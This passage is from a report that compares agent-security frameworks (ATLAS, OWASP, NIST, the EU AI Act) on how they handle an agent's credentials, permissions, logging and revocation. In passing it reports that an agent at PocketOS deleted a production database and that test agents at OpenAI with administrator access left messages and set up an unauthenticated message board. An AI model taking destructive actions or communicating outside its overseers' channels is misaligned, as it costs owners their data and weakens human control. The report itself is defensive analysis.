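The ATLAS defences deal with agents more directly than ATT&CK's do:

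- An agent that represents a user should have no permissions that the user lacks, and the company should decommission it when nobody needs it any more.
- A tool that several agents share should take on the identity, permissions and restrictions of the agent calling it.
- The company should log an agent's identity, its intermediate steps, the data it opens and the tools it uses.

MITRE's logging advice, revised in June 2026, doesn't specify a format, a retention period or an identifier for each credential, so a company could follow it and still be unable to match an agent's records with those of another service. The guidance on decommissioning covers a planned step and doesn't explain how to cut off a stolen token quickly.

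ATLAS also has an entry for destroying data through an agent's tools, which it grades as realized. The entry describes an adversary who invokes the tool. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the production database with no adversary involved, so a company that plans only for the attackers in ATLAS could overlook that kind of accident.

### OWASP's lists of risks

OWASP's lists are voluntary too. The third risk in its December 2025 top ten for agentic applications, "Identity and Privilege Abuse", covers agents that reuse privileges, increase them or pass them to other agents. According to Aikido, a security company, the examples include keeping login keys in an agent's memory and delegating without narrowing permissions. The remedies include short-lived credentials, permissions for each task, a separate identity for each agent and an authorization check on every action.

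An older OWASP list, from 2025, covers machine identities, which OWASP calls non-human identities (NHIs). Its ten risks include leaked secrets, excessive permissions, long-lived secrets, and identities that remain active after the program or employee that needed them is gone. Another, "NHI Reuse", is the use of one identity for several applications or services. OWASP recommends giving each application or service its own identity, because an attacker who compromises a shared one can reach everything that uses it. None of the ten risks is about missing logs.

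OWASP has a third list for the Model Context Protocol. Its first entry, as summarised by Kenney and colleagues, covers hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens and secrets left in a model's memory or in protocol logs. Another entry covers missing audit records. Kenney and colleagues also cite OWASP's general guidance on language models, which recommends that ordinary code handle privileged functions so that the model never receives the token.

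These lists help identify what a company has overlooked. They are harder to audit against because they use vague terms such as "short-lived," which could mean that a token lasts ten minutes or a day.

### NIST's controls and its work on agents

NIST Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5, is the most detailed of these documents. It requires organizations to protect stored passwords, keys and other authenticators from disclosure and to replace them after a compromise. Organizations must also change a group account's authenticator when someone leaves the group. An optional control permits shared accounts only under conditions the organization has set. Other controls cover least privilege and the removal of unneeded accounts.

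An audit record has to show what happened, when, where, what caused it, whether it succeeded, and which people or programs were involved. The organization chooses which events to log and how long to keep the records. This lets a hospital and a small agency use the same requirements, but an organization that chooses badly can meet them as written and still lack the log entry it needs.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group run by MITRE's non-profit arm, matches these controls to ATT&CK's techniques. Its *T1550.001 Application Access Token Mappings*, which uses version 9 of ATT&CK, links the use of stolen tokens to controls that include identifier management, protection of stored information and system monitoring. Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, explain that such tools are usually tied to the ATT&CK version that was current when developers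 built them, while MITRE updates the catalogue twice a year. A company that relies on an old mapping may therefore miss newer techniques.

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), a guidance document, advises against trusting a request just because it comes from inside the company's network. Instead, a policy system decides on access to each resource for each session, and a component outside the requesting program enforces the decision. In a brief discussion of software agents, the document calls their authentication an open issue and warns of what amounts to the confused deputy problem.

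NIST has since begun to adapt its controls to AI. In August 2025, it proposed "overlays", which select controls from the main catalogue and adjust them for a particular use, and planned one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, and asked for views on how existing standards could be used to identify agents, limit their authority and record their actions. The concept papers and NIST's January request for information on agent security propose work and collect views, but don't require companies to do anything.

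### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. The provider and the company using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later date covers AI in regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, but the bug-report agent probably would not, even though it can read every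 customer's exports.

Six months of logs would have been enough to trace the Drift intrusion back to its start, but for most high-risk systems the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain. A provider could record the model's recommendations and errors without recording which token was used to open which file. The Act also requires appropriate cybersecurity but sets no specific rules for storing or revoking an agent's keys.

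### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Storage | Permissions | Logging | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK (voluntary) | Keep tokens out of containers that don't need them | Least privilege; approved applications only | Names log sources and patterns; no retention period | Remove suspicious applications; no procedure for tokens |
| ATLAS (voluntary) | Filter credentials from prompts and outputs | No more than the user has; shared tools act as the calling agent | Agent's identity, steps, data and tools; no format or retention period | Decommission unused agents |
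| OWASP's lists (voluntary) | Avoid hard-coded and leaked secrets | Separate identities; permissions for each task | Covered for the Model Context Protocol, but not among the machine identity risks | Remove unused identities; use short-lived credentials |
| NIST 800-53 (binding on US federal agencies) | Protect keys and passwords from disclosure | Least privilege; conditions for shared accounts | Lists what a record must show; the organization sets the retention period | Replace compromised credentials; disable unneeded accounts |
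| NIST zero trust (guidance) | No detailed rules | A decision for each session | Collect data on access and use it to improve policy | Check again for each new session |
| EU AI Act (binding, not yet applicable) | No specific rules | No specific rules for credentials | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | No specific rules |

The frameworks agree most on permissions. Their requirements are weakest on revocation, where even NIST leaves the speed and most of the procedure to the organization.

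### The shared account at OpenAI

The package-service credential that OpenAI's research workloads shared before the Hugging Face intrusion is a good case on which to compare these documents.

At OpenAI, many workloads used one credential for the same system. OWASP's entry on the reuse of machine identities describes this weakness most directly. MITRE ATT&CK recommends limiting "credential overlap across systems", which is close but concerns one credential that opens several systems, so a check based only on that wording might have passed OpenAI's setup.

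The most suitable control is in ATLAS. It has a shared tool take on the identity of the agent calling it, so the tool would have had to identify that agent. NIST's optional control on shared accounts would have required OpenAI to set conditions for using them. But those conditions could have been weak, and as a private company OpenAI had no general duty to apply the control.

OpenAI would have needed to combine two of these measures to get a usable log. Entries that followed NIST's list of contents would have included a time, an action and an account, but every workload would have appeared under the same account name. With separate identities and the records that ATLAS recommends, staff could have seen which test run was leaving notes in May and cut off that run alone. The AI Act would not have helped, because its duties had not begun and a test of hacking skills isn't one of its high-risk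 uses.

Separate identities would not have fixed the flaw that gave the agents administrator access. They also would not have helped with the message board the agents started in July, because that part of the service did not require a login. NIST's zero-trust guidance addresses the missing login by calling for authentication before any access. Even a good log might have changed little in June, because responders already knew about the agents' messages and let the test continue.

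### Evidence of adoption and effect

It is hard to find evidence that following any of these frameworks reduces the misuse of agents' credentials. Version 20 of ATT&CK contains 703 detection strategies for companies' systems, but that count doesn't measure how many attacks the strategies catch. ATLAS grades how well established each attack is but has no similar grade for the defences it lists.

There is better evidence that common software doesn't provide these controls by default. Dantuluri and Sundi compared agent software with eight requirements, including narrower permissions at each delegation, short-lived credentials, revocation and a complete audit record. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them by default. Developers can add the controls themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how many companies lack them.

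Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine technical standards and methods, including OAuth, SPIFFE and macaroons, with the same eight requirements. Six of the requirements were each fully met by at least one of the nine. None of the nine fully met the other two, which are prompt revocation and a complete, tamper-evident audit record. These ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications, and they rate the Model Context Protocol's support for revocation as partial in one table and absent in another. Still, a company that follows the frameworks' advice to log and revoke would probably have to build part of the system itself.
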